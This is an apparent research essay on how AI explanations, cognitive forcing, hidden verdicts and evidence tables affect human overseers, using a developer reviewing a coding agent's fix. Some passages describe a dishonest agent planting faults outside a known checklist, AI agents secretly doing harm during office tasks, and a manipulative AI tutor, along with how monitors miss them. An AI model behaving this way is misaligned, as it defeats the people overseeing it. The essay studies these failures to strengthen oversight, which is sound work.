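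Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection machine adds a new actor to the decision and brings its designers into the chain of responsibility. If a doctor makes a mistake after a misleading question, someone has to work out who is to blame. They also advise against building a machine so complex that it becomes another "black box", since an overseer would then have two systems to check.

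A fixed checklist is much simpler. For any change to date code, it might include checks for dates before 1970, leap days, time zones and the hour when clocks change. The company writes it before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leave out the item that would expose its mistake. The checklist would catch both the rounding fault and the time-zone fault if the developer ran the checks. A good way to write one is to ask experts how they reason about a case, as the two specialists who reviewed the taxonomy suggested.

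But a checklist covers only the kinds of fault its writers thought of, and a dishonest agent that knows the list could introduce only faults that aren't on it. Experienced overseers may find, as the spine specialists did, that it covers things they always consider. Going through the list also takes time on every change.

Drawing the questions from more than one source avoids some of this. The agent can ask about what it knows it hasn't tested, and the checklist can cover the common faults. After the agent has finished, the developer can also pick one place at random and examine it. In the example with five places, this check finds the fault only 20% of the time, but the agent can't lower that figure.

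The company can also estimate q from experience. When someone finds a fault after a merge, they can check whether any question in the agent's report pointed to where it was. The count must also include faults the developers caught before merging, because a question that worked leaves no fault to find later. If the questions point to faults no more often than random choices would, the developers would do better to choose for themselves where to look.

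## Making the overseer decide first, wait, or complete a partial explanation

Designers can use a question to show the developer that she lacks a piece of information. They can also give her all the information but change when she gets it. They might have her read the code and choose "merge" or "don't merge" before she sees the agent's report, or make the report take half a minute to load. Both are examples of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting an answer.

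This kind of forcing only delays the explanation. The delay ends by itself, and the developer then reads the same report and verdict she would have read without it. It helps only if she has used the time to form a view that the verdict can contradict. Version B's question about dates before 1970, by contrast, stays open until somebody looks in the database.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from research on medical diagnosis. Doctors often make mistakes because they settle on a diagnosis too early, even though they know enough to get it right. Medical schools can teach them about such biases and hope they remember the lesson later. Cognitive forcing instead intervenes while they are deciding, for example with a checklist, a pause before they commit to a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative first.

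Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation and its explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, a better explanation won't help much unless something makes people examine it.

Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with something lower in carbohydrates that tasted similar, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with an estimate of how each would change the carbohydrates and the flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Given a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.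 A careful person could catch this by comparing the list with the photo.

Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident it was. The remaining three designs used forcing:

- **On demand.** The suggestion appeared only if people clicked a button.
- **Decide first.** People gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
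- **Wait.** A message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

Buçinca and colleagues thought people who decided first would be curious why the AI disagreed with them. They analysed the answers of 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to replace.

| Meals | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing |
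|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues report the first and last rows. The middle row follows from them, because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals.

### How much forcing won back

On the meals the AI got wrong, people scored 41 percentage points lower with its advice and ordinary explanations than with no AI. Forcing reduced that gap by 19 points, but people still did much better on these meals without AI.

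Forcing seems to have made people scrutinize the AI's suggestions. The share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, while the share who made some other mistake stayed about the same (27% and 26%). If people had only become suspicious and picked something else at random, most would have picked another wrong ingredient. Choosing the best replacement as well was much harder. On the meals the AI got wrong, only 9% of people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement with forcing, compared with 3% with ordinary explanations and 18% without AI.

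Accuracy over all meals rose by only 1 point, though a gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by almost 5. So people probably did about 5 points worse on the meals the AI got right. This estimate is rough, since an error of a point or two in the totals would change it a lot. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions.

If the loss is real, whether forcing raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be that share. Forcing breaks even when

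19 × e = 5 × (1 − e)

which gives e = 21%. An agent that gets 2 fixes in 100 wrong is far below that. Forcing might still be worthwhile for the developer, because a fault that corrupts customer records costs much more than a good fix that she holds back for a day.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. But it suggests a weakness in deciding first. People gave their first answers under the same conditions as the group without AI, so about half of those answers should have been right on the meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong. If this design then did roughly as well as forcing in general, many people must have given up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

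### Who dislikes forcing, and who gains from it

People found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. There were clearer correlations on the meals the AI got wrong, where people who liked and trusted their interface more did worse, and people who found the task difficult were better at spotting the right ingredient.

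Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because people would rather not use the interfaces that make them think. The correlations may also arise because people who notice the AI's mistakes, such as missing a plateful of rice, have good reason to trust it less and not want to use it again. Either way, users' ratings are a poor guide to which interface helps them catch more errors.

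The researchers also used four questions to measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. They split participants by score into a higher and a lower half and looked again at the meals the AI got wrong.

| | Higher half: ordinary → forcing | Lower half: ordinary → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
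| Got both steps right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

All three changes were statistically significant in the higher half, but only the first was in the lower half. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they tested each half separately without testing whether the two differed, and the gains in finding the right ingredient, 21 and 17 points, are close.

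The half of participants who enjoyed thinking more trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less, while the other half rated the two about the same. Perhaps those who enjoyed thinking more would have thought about the meals anyway and found the extra step a nuisance.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

A partial explanation leaves out some of the content, so readers have to reconstruct what is missing. Ghosh and colleagues, who tested prompts on AI-written plans, count it as cognitive forcing for this reason. Of the designs in this section, it is the closest to an explanation that provokes questions.

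*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making: Reducing Overreliance on AI Systems Through Partial Explanations* tested partial explanations most directly. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them even less.

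So the partial solution helped, but only compared with showing none of the solution. The more of the solution people saw, the less they relied on wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the argument for leaving gaps predicts. A likely reason, based on Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort, is that a complete solution can be easier to check, and removing steps makes checking take more effort.

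It also takes out places where an error could show. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, one of which is wrong. A careful reader of the complete explanation will come to the wrong step and, let us say, recognise it. If the explanation shows only five steps, the wrong one is among them half the time. Otherwise she has to work out the missing steps and notice that they don't lead to the AI's answer. If she manages that 40% of the time, her total chance is

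0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

The partial explanation therefore helps people catch more errors only if it gets many more of them to read carefully. If 60% of people read the complete explanation carefully, about 86% would have to read the partial one just as carefully to catch as many errors.

Readers may also not notice that an explanation is incomplete. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues question whether people know what information an explanation lacks, and describe how people read too much into what it leaves unspecified. This is another reason for an agent to mark any gaps it leaves.

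None of this is strong evidence against version B, because the agent in that version withholds nothing it has worked out. The result on partial solutions counts against a different design, in which the agent knows how its code converts ten dates but hides five of the conversions for the developer to work out.

### Chatbots that are awkward on purpose

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried a wider range of obstacles. They asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on set topics, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. Each person wrote one paragraph alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that were awkward in different ways:

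- The prompt had to contain at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as the prompt.
- People had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied.
- The reply was readable only while people held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and people had to slide a timer to see it again.
- The chatbot wrote one sentence at a time.
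- The chatbot only asked questions.

Every version raised people's workload and their sense that the text was their own, and took longer on average than writing without a chatbot. People needed about three minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and roughly twice as long with either the 20-word rule or the chatbot that only asked questions.

When people later tried to reproduce what they had written in the session, they recalled 38% of the text written with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of the text written alone. The chatbot that only asked questions raised recall by 40 points, more than any other version. Drafting an answer first was the only obstacle that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who decided before seeing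 the AI's answer showed no measurable learning.

It also mattered what people spent their effort on. Those who had to hold down keys or restart a timer complained that they were working to get the text back when they wanted to think about it. Chen and Gero had already dropped a version with a long wait because it seemed punitive in a quick exchange. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had to wait 30 seconds per meal, but only for a block of 13 meals in a paid experiment. A developer who has to wait that long for every report could read her email instead of thinking about the report.

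Some people also got around the obstacles. One padded a prompt with long strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. A developer who must record an opinion before she sees the report can just as easily type "looks fine" every time.

The experiment measured writing and memory and included no planted errors to catch, so it is better evidence of how people react to forcing than of whether forcing improves oversight.

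### Does the effect hold elsewhere?

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve reliance on AI, but they cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues to support this, so their review adds no independent evidence. Later experiments have had mixed results.

The best support for deciding first comes from simulated court cases. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) modelled the two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* on a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The system gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it. According to figures they cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

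In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A supposed AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right on the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses on the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before judging the case, and the other half judged first. Across both experiments, wrong ratings made people less accurate, especially when people saw them before judging.

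A first judgement protects people only if they keep it when the AI disagrees. In an earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and were told that the program was right 68% of the time. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Such stubbornness would help if their first answers were mostly right, but it would also make them reject correct advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that people who decide first are anchored on their own answer when they interpret the AI's. Deciding first could therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance.

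Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs helped least for people low in need for cognition, which partly supports Buçinca and colleagues' view that forcing depends on people's willingness to think. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

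Forcing also doesn't always work in medicine, the field it came from. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW on doctors and medical students, without any AI. After each of ten cases designed to mislead them, participants with the checklist had to ask themselves whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 for participants without it, a difference that chance could explain.

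The checklist did not significantly slow people down either, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool, and some reconsidered a case because of it. About three quarters of the people who started the online trial gave no usable set of answers. That left 76 participants instead of the 168 the researchers had wanted, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

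These experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly when forcing works, but it may work only when people can do the task themselves. In the meal experiment, they could see the rice in the photo, and in the court experiment all the witnesses agreed. Someone who thinks harder about such a case will often find the answer. The medical cases were difficult even for doctors, who solved fewer than a third of them. A developer who decides first will catch the date fault if she thinks of negative numbers. If she doesn't, she will choose "merge", read a report that agrees with her and become more confident.

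Her expertise could still make forcing work better for her than for the people in these experiments. There is little evidence either way, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

Having people decide first has also become the standard way to measure reliance on AI. In 20 of those studies, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, so researchers could count how often they changed their minds. Much of what researchers know about overreliance therefore comes from people who had to think about the question first. Overreliance may well be higher in everyday use, where the AI's answer usually comes first.

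Even when forcing works, the developer eventually reads the agent's verdict and the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that such designs explain only the option the machine has chosen and give no useful information about the others. In the meal experiment, the explanation compared replacements for the carrots and didn't mention the rice. Someone who had correctly picked the rice then saw several figures in favour of replacing the carrots and none in favour of replacing the rice, which may be why so many people gave up a right answer. A designer could avoid that by never showing the verdict.

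## Showing the evidence without the verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposes that AI tools should give evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the person. He calls this evaluative AI. Because these tools deliberately leave out the verdict, experiments with them come close to testing whether deliberate gaps help overseers. But the tools also give people more evidence than usual, which might help with or without a verdict.

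### Bluster and Prudence

Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. If you change your mind, Prudence does the same for the new option. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and three chose Bluster. He thinks that most AI decision tools are like Bluster, and that cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's advice.

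His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses, drops the unlikely ones and leaves three for the doctor to explore. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). She can then look at melanoma the same way.

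Evidence against an option is important to Miller's argument. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who stuck to their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation doesn't help much with that search because it only supports the AI's answer.

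For the date fix, the developer might see this:

| Evidence that the fix is sound | Evidence that it is faulty |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | No test covers dates before 1970 |
| The dates that customers reported now come out right | The new code drops fractions, which rounds negative numbers up |
| The change is only a few lines long | The database stores dates of birth |

This doesn't fully hide the agent's verdict, because an agent that submits a fix presumably thinks it is finished. A separate system could produce the table without having implied an answer.

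Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that matter, don't come up often and leave time to explore. A developer with forty reports a week may not have that time. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. People who prefer Prudence during a talk may still find working with Prudence all week difficult.

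### Measuring the weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a tool of this kind around a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

weight = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given not-h) ]

The top of the fraction is the chance of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

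Suppose a town has equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses. 60% of the low-priced houses are old, as are 20% of the medium-priced and 10% of the high-priced ones. A buyer learns that a house is old. The weights, in base-2 logarithms, are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Old houses in this group | Old houses in the other two | Weight | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 60% | 15% | +2 | 67% |
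| Medium price | 20% | 35% | −0.8 | 22% |
| High price | 10% | 40% | −2 | 11% |

A tool that explained only its own answer would show the +2 for a low price. Showing all three weights lets the buyer compare the answers. The weights of several facts can be added if the facts are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

The weight leaves out how likely the hypothesis already was. A weight of +2 multiplies the odds by four, whatever they were before. If 2 in 100 fixes are faulty, a fact with a weight of +2 for "faulty" raises the chance of a fault from 2% to only about 7.5%. A developer who sees that fact labelled as strong evidence could easily overestimate the risk and hold back a sound fix. A tool that hides its verdict should therefore still show her how often the agent's fixes turn out to be faulty.

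### House prices in Iowa

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. A simple statistical model had also judged the houses and was wrong about half of them. The researchers divided people into three groups:

- **Verdict.** People saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence for it.
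- **Hidden verdict.** People saw the same weights, but not the answer they belonged to.
- **All the evidence.** People saw the weights for all three prices and no answer.

| | Verdict | Hidden verdict | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

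For the two groups without a verdict, overreliance means choosing the same wrong answer as the model, and underreliance means choosing differently when the model was right. People divided 100 points among the three prices, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between their points and the truth, so it measures both accuracy and confidence. The group with all the evidence scored significantly better than the other two groups. The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance.

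Hiding the verdict reduced overreliance by about 20 points whether or not people saw the extra evidence. But people who saw only the evidence for the hidden verdict also agreed with the model much less when it was right, which weakens the case for leaving a gap. They chose its answer 58.7% of the time when it was right and 54.2% when it was wrong, a difference of 4.5 points. The difference was 8.3 points in the group that saw the verdict and 22.3 in the group that saw all the evidence. Hiding the verdict made people follow the model less but didn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones, whereas evidence about the alternatives did.

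In a second experiment, Le and colleagues had 95 other people explain their choices. Those who couldn't see the verdict often ignored the weights and judged from the house's features, probably because evidence is hard to use if you don't know what it is evidence for. But Gajos and Mamykina's participants did well with an explanation and no recommendation, perhaps because their explanation pointed more directly to an answer.

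With the best design, people who saw all the evidence followed wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw the verdict, but they also departed from right answers 6.6 points more often. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the design improves on showing the verdict only when the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. That threshold is close to the rough figure of 21% for cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, and far above the developer's 2%.

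For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose medium, but the right answer was high. Leaving out the verdict left no real question open, because the evidence clearly favoured one answer. When the evidence for two prices was about equal, people noticed the uncertainty and looked more closely at the house's features. Whether the display prompted scrutiny therefore depended on the evidence as well as on the missing verdict.

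### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who check sentences written by Google's language model Gemini. Unlike the house-price task, this is a form of oversight, so the study comes closest to testing evidence without a verdict on a real oversight task.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. A second AI, the checker, worked through each sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, reasoned about each claim and judged the sentence as a whole.

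The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while ordinary raters from an online platform were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Jain and colleagues looked for the sentences on which people did better, although a company that cared only about average accuracy would drop the human raters.

To find them, they ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs in the wrong format. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common answer. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, confidence was 61%. Under this method, called confidence-based routing, a sentence went to people if confidence was 62% or lower, and otherwise the checker's answer stood.

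On the 280 sentences sent to people, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%. Using the human answers got about 30 more sentences right, which raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. These figures slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it.

### Nine kinds of help for raters

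Jain and colleagues then asked what kind of help would make people better at these difficult sentences. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of people, and compared the results on the 280 sentences. In every version, people could also search the web themselves.

One group had no help. Another saw the checker's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotes the checker had selected. Six more groups saw combinations of the checker's reasoning, its judgment and its confidence. Every group that saw the reasoning also saw the quotes and search results. The last group saw a debate in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not.

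The table shows how often raters were right with no help, with the evidence alone, and with the evidence, reasoning and judgment together.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but only 67.3% fits the results for the separate cases.

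Search results and quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and judgment helped even more when it was right, but lowered accuracy so much when it was wrong that the overall gain mostly disappeared. Accuracy in those cases was 45%. Since there were only two possible labels, raters gave the checker's wrong answer more often than the right one, despite warnings in several places that its output could be misleading.

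On the checker's mistakes, raters who saw only its judgment did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, but those who saw the judgment with a confidence score did, as did those who saw it with the reasoning and evidence. Giving reasons may make people more likely to accept a verdict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people relied more on an AI's prediction when it came with an explanation. The increase was largely in cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

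The debate did not help. Raters who saw it were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided group, though the difference could be due to chance. It didn't make them overrely on the checker, but it also didn't help when the checker was right. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest form of help, so people may have stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained the checker to argue both sides, and the debate included no rebuttals. A debate without these problems might work better. Still, the result suggests that showing evidence for both answers doesn't always help, even though it did with house prices.

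Overreliance persisted even when raters could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. This bonus raised the accuracy of raters without help from 61% to 67% on the sentences the checker got wrong. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the checker's evidence, reasoning and judgment still did much worse on these sentences than those who were offered it and had no help. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a bonus did reduce overreliance. Extra effort may help more when checking whether a line crosses a wall than when checking a well-written argument.

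The advantage of search results and quotes is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. If none of them had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this good or this bad about 19% of the time. Search results and quotes also weren't significantly better than most of the other kinds of help. The harm from combining the evidence with reasoning and judgment is much harder to explain by chance.

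### When raters know the task

In a third wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. Unaided raters were now right about 74.1% of the same 280 sentences. Showing raters search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the judgment and the checker's confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

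Practice is the obvious explanation, and some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the better raters may have been more likely to come back. Either way, help that benefits weak raters can be useless or harmful for strong ones. An experienced developer may already know where to find everything in an evidence table, so the table might do little more than save her the time of looking it up.

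A company also couldn't choose an interface once and keep it. After the second wave, Jain and colleagues had good evidence that search results and quotes helped their raters most. By the third wave, raters from the same pool did as well without any help.

### Two likely answers in place of one

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend these results beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, and records of AI assistants that may have deceived their users. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

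Routing barely improved accuracy. On the held-out items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

The AI's confidence did not help find deception. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. In one set of records, AI agents carried out ordinary office tasks and sometimes secretly did something harmful as well. GPT-5-mini was confidently wrong about roughly 40% of these records. Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure would leave many of those errors with the AI. If a company sent the developer only the fixes that an AI reviewer was unsure about, she would never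 see the faults it had confidently missed.

The kind of deception might be a better guide to whether a person or an AI should check a case. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed manipulation that the AI checker missed, such as steering a user towards giving out a researcher's email address. The AI checker noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. These patterns come from few cases, so they are better used to suggest further tests than to set routing rules.

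Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help for the items on which the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This is partway to evaluative AI because it gives people a choice, but it still offers verdicts and reasons for them.

| Low-confidence items | Without help | With two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
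| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The gain of nearly 10 points is large and took people slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But most of it came from the items the AI had right, and chance could explain the small gain on the others. By majority vote, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. So the two answers mainly helped individuals on items the AI already had right.

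When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The order of the alternatives can reveal the AI's verdict, and listing them in random order would avoid that.

In the other kind of help, the AI broke each item into smaller tasks and sent people the ones it was unsure about. This failed completely on the 17 deception items. In one conversation, the tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The AI divided the conversation into ten gardening tasks, about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the tasks involved judging whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who helped had no chance to report it.

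### Who chooses the evidence

An evidence table for the date fix could mislead the developer in the same way as a question that points to the wrong place. The developer might correctly weigh ten facts about time zones and still miss the fault in dates before 1970.

Jain and colleagues used a separate program to reject any output from the checker with a quote that didn't appear word for word in the search results. The checker could still choose a bad source or an irrelevant passage, but it couldn't invent one. This deals with the main weakness in Danry and colleagues' experiment on news headlines, where readers had no way to tell an invented fact from a real one. In the developer's case, a program could run the tests itself and copy their results into the report.

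Letting people look beyond the evidence an AI selected also helps, because an overseer who sees only that evidence depends on the AI almost as much as if it had given her the verdict. Raters in the fact-checking study could open the linked pages or do their own search. The participants who judged houses could compare the weights with the features.

### Useful information or a useful gap?

Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence without conclusions forces people to think analytically, as cognitive forcing does. If that is right, their result supports leaving questions open. But raters may do better simply because a good quote gives them more information, rather than because the verdict is withheld.

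Several findings support this simpler reading. The fact-checking participants studied by Warren and colleagues always saw the AI's verdict, and they still rated the evidence as the most useful information. In early trials, with unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, some people read the evidence and ignored the AI altogether. The researchers changed the task and added a time limit to make people pay attention to the AI's output. So people can engage with evidence even when they can see the verdict.

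In the Google DeepMind study, about five sixths of the gain from search results and quotes came from sentences the checker had judged correctly, as one would expect if the checker had simply found good sources. If the missing verdict had provoked people to investigate, they should also have done clearly better where the checker was wrong, but they gained only 2.5 points there. The lack of benefit for practised raters is consistent with both explanations, since they may have known how to find the sources themselves or may already have been investigating thoroughly.

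Doctors can also use an AI's output critically when they can see its verdict. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital project in Norway for 18 months. The AI estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of its predictions did, because they could compare it with their own assessment. They had decided on treatment before they saw the prediction. The study gives only weak support for critical use, because the project involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians' trust in the tool doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes.

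Information can't fully explain the results, though. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and judgment had the same search results and quotes as those who saw the evidence alone, yet they did far worse when the checker was wrong. Something in the extra material must have led them away from the right answer. Leaving it out therefore helps, but it doesn't necessarily prompt raters to ask questions.

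The house-price experiment separates these effects a little. When people saw the same evidence without the model's verdict, they followed the model less but were no better at judging when to follow it. Hiding the verdict removed useful guidance along with a bad influence, and there was no sign that it made people scrutinize the evidence. It may even have made them give up on using the evidence.

### An experiment to tell them apart

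The fact-checking study lacked a group that saw the search results, quotes and judgment without the reasoning. If the missing verdict matters, that group should do worse than raters with the evidence alone. A fuller experiment would also need to find out whether any difference comes from the verdict's influence or from curiosity about what is missing. Five groups of raters could do this:

| Group | Sources and quotes | Verdict |
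|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No | None |
| Verdict only | No | Shown |
| Both | Yes | Shown |
| Evidence only | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Marked gap | Yes | Raters learn that the AI has one and will not see it |

If evidence helps because it is useful information, "both" should beat "verdict only", and hiding the verdict should add little. If the verdict misleads people, "evidence only" should beat "both" on the cases where the verdict is wrong. If an unanswered question makes people look more closely, "marked gap" should beat "evidence only", because the two groups have the same evidence and differ only in whether they know something is missing.

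The experiment should include some sentences for which the supplied quotes lack the deciding fact. Raters who use only what is on the screen will do no better on these than unaided raters. If withholding the verdict makes raters curious, they will search for the missing fact, and a record of their searches would show this. The researchers should also test giving raters a specific question, such as whether a date in the sentence matches the source, because telling them only that the AI has a hidden verdict gives them nothing in particular to look up.

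*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows the same person an AI's prediction and its explanation in stages, which separates their effects within one decision. This design needs fewer participants than one with separate groups. But if people have to answer at every stage, they will already have formed a view before the next piece arrives. Using separate groups would avoid adding this forcing to an experiment that isn't meant to test it.

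To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 58% and 64% on sentences the AI gets wrong, the researchers would need about 1,030 ratings of such sentences in each group. If the AI is wrong on two in five sentences, as the checker was on the difficult ones, each group would need roughly 2,600 ratings in all, and more if each person rates many sentences. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many. The researchers should also bring the same raters back for several sessions, because an interface that helps on the first day may no longer help once people know the task.

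## Complacency when the system is usually right

The first question about dates before 1970 is new to the developer. Ten weeks later she has read 400 reports, and if 2 in every 100 fixes are faulty, about 392 described sound work. The argument for version B assumes that she is still following up the questions by then. Experiments on questions, forcing and hidden verdicts seldom test this assumption, because most last one session and many use an AI that is wrong a quarter or half of the time. Research on people who monitor automation, and on people who search for things that are rarely there, comes closer to testing it.

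### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

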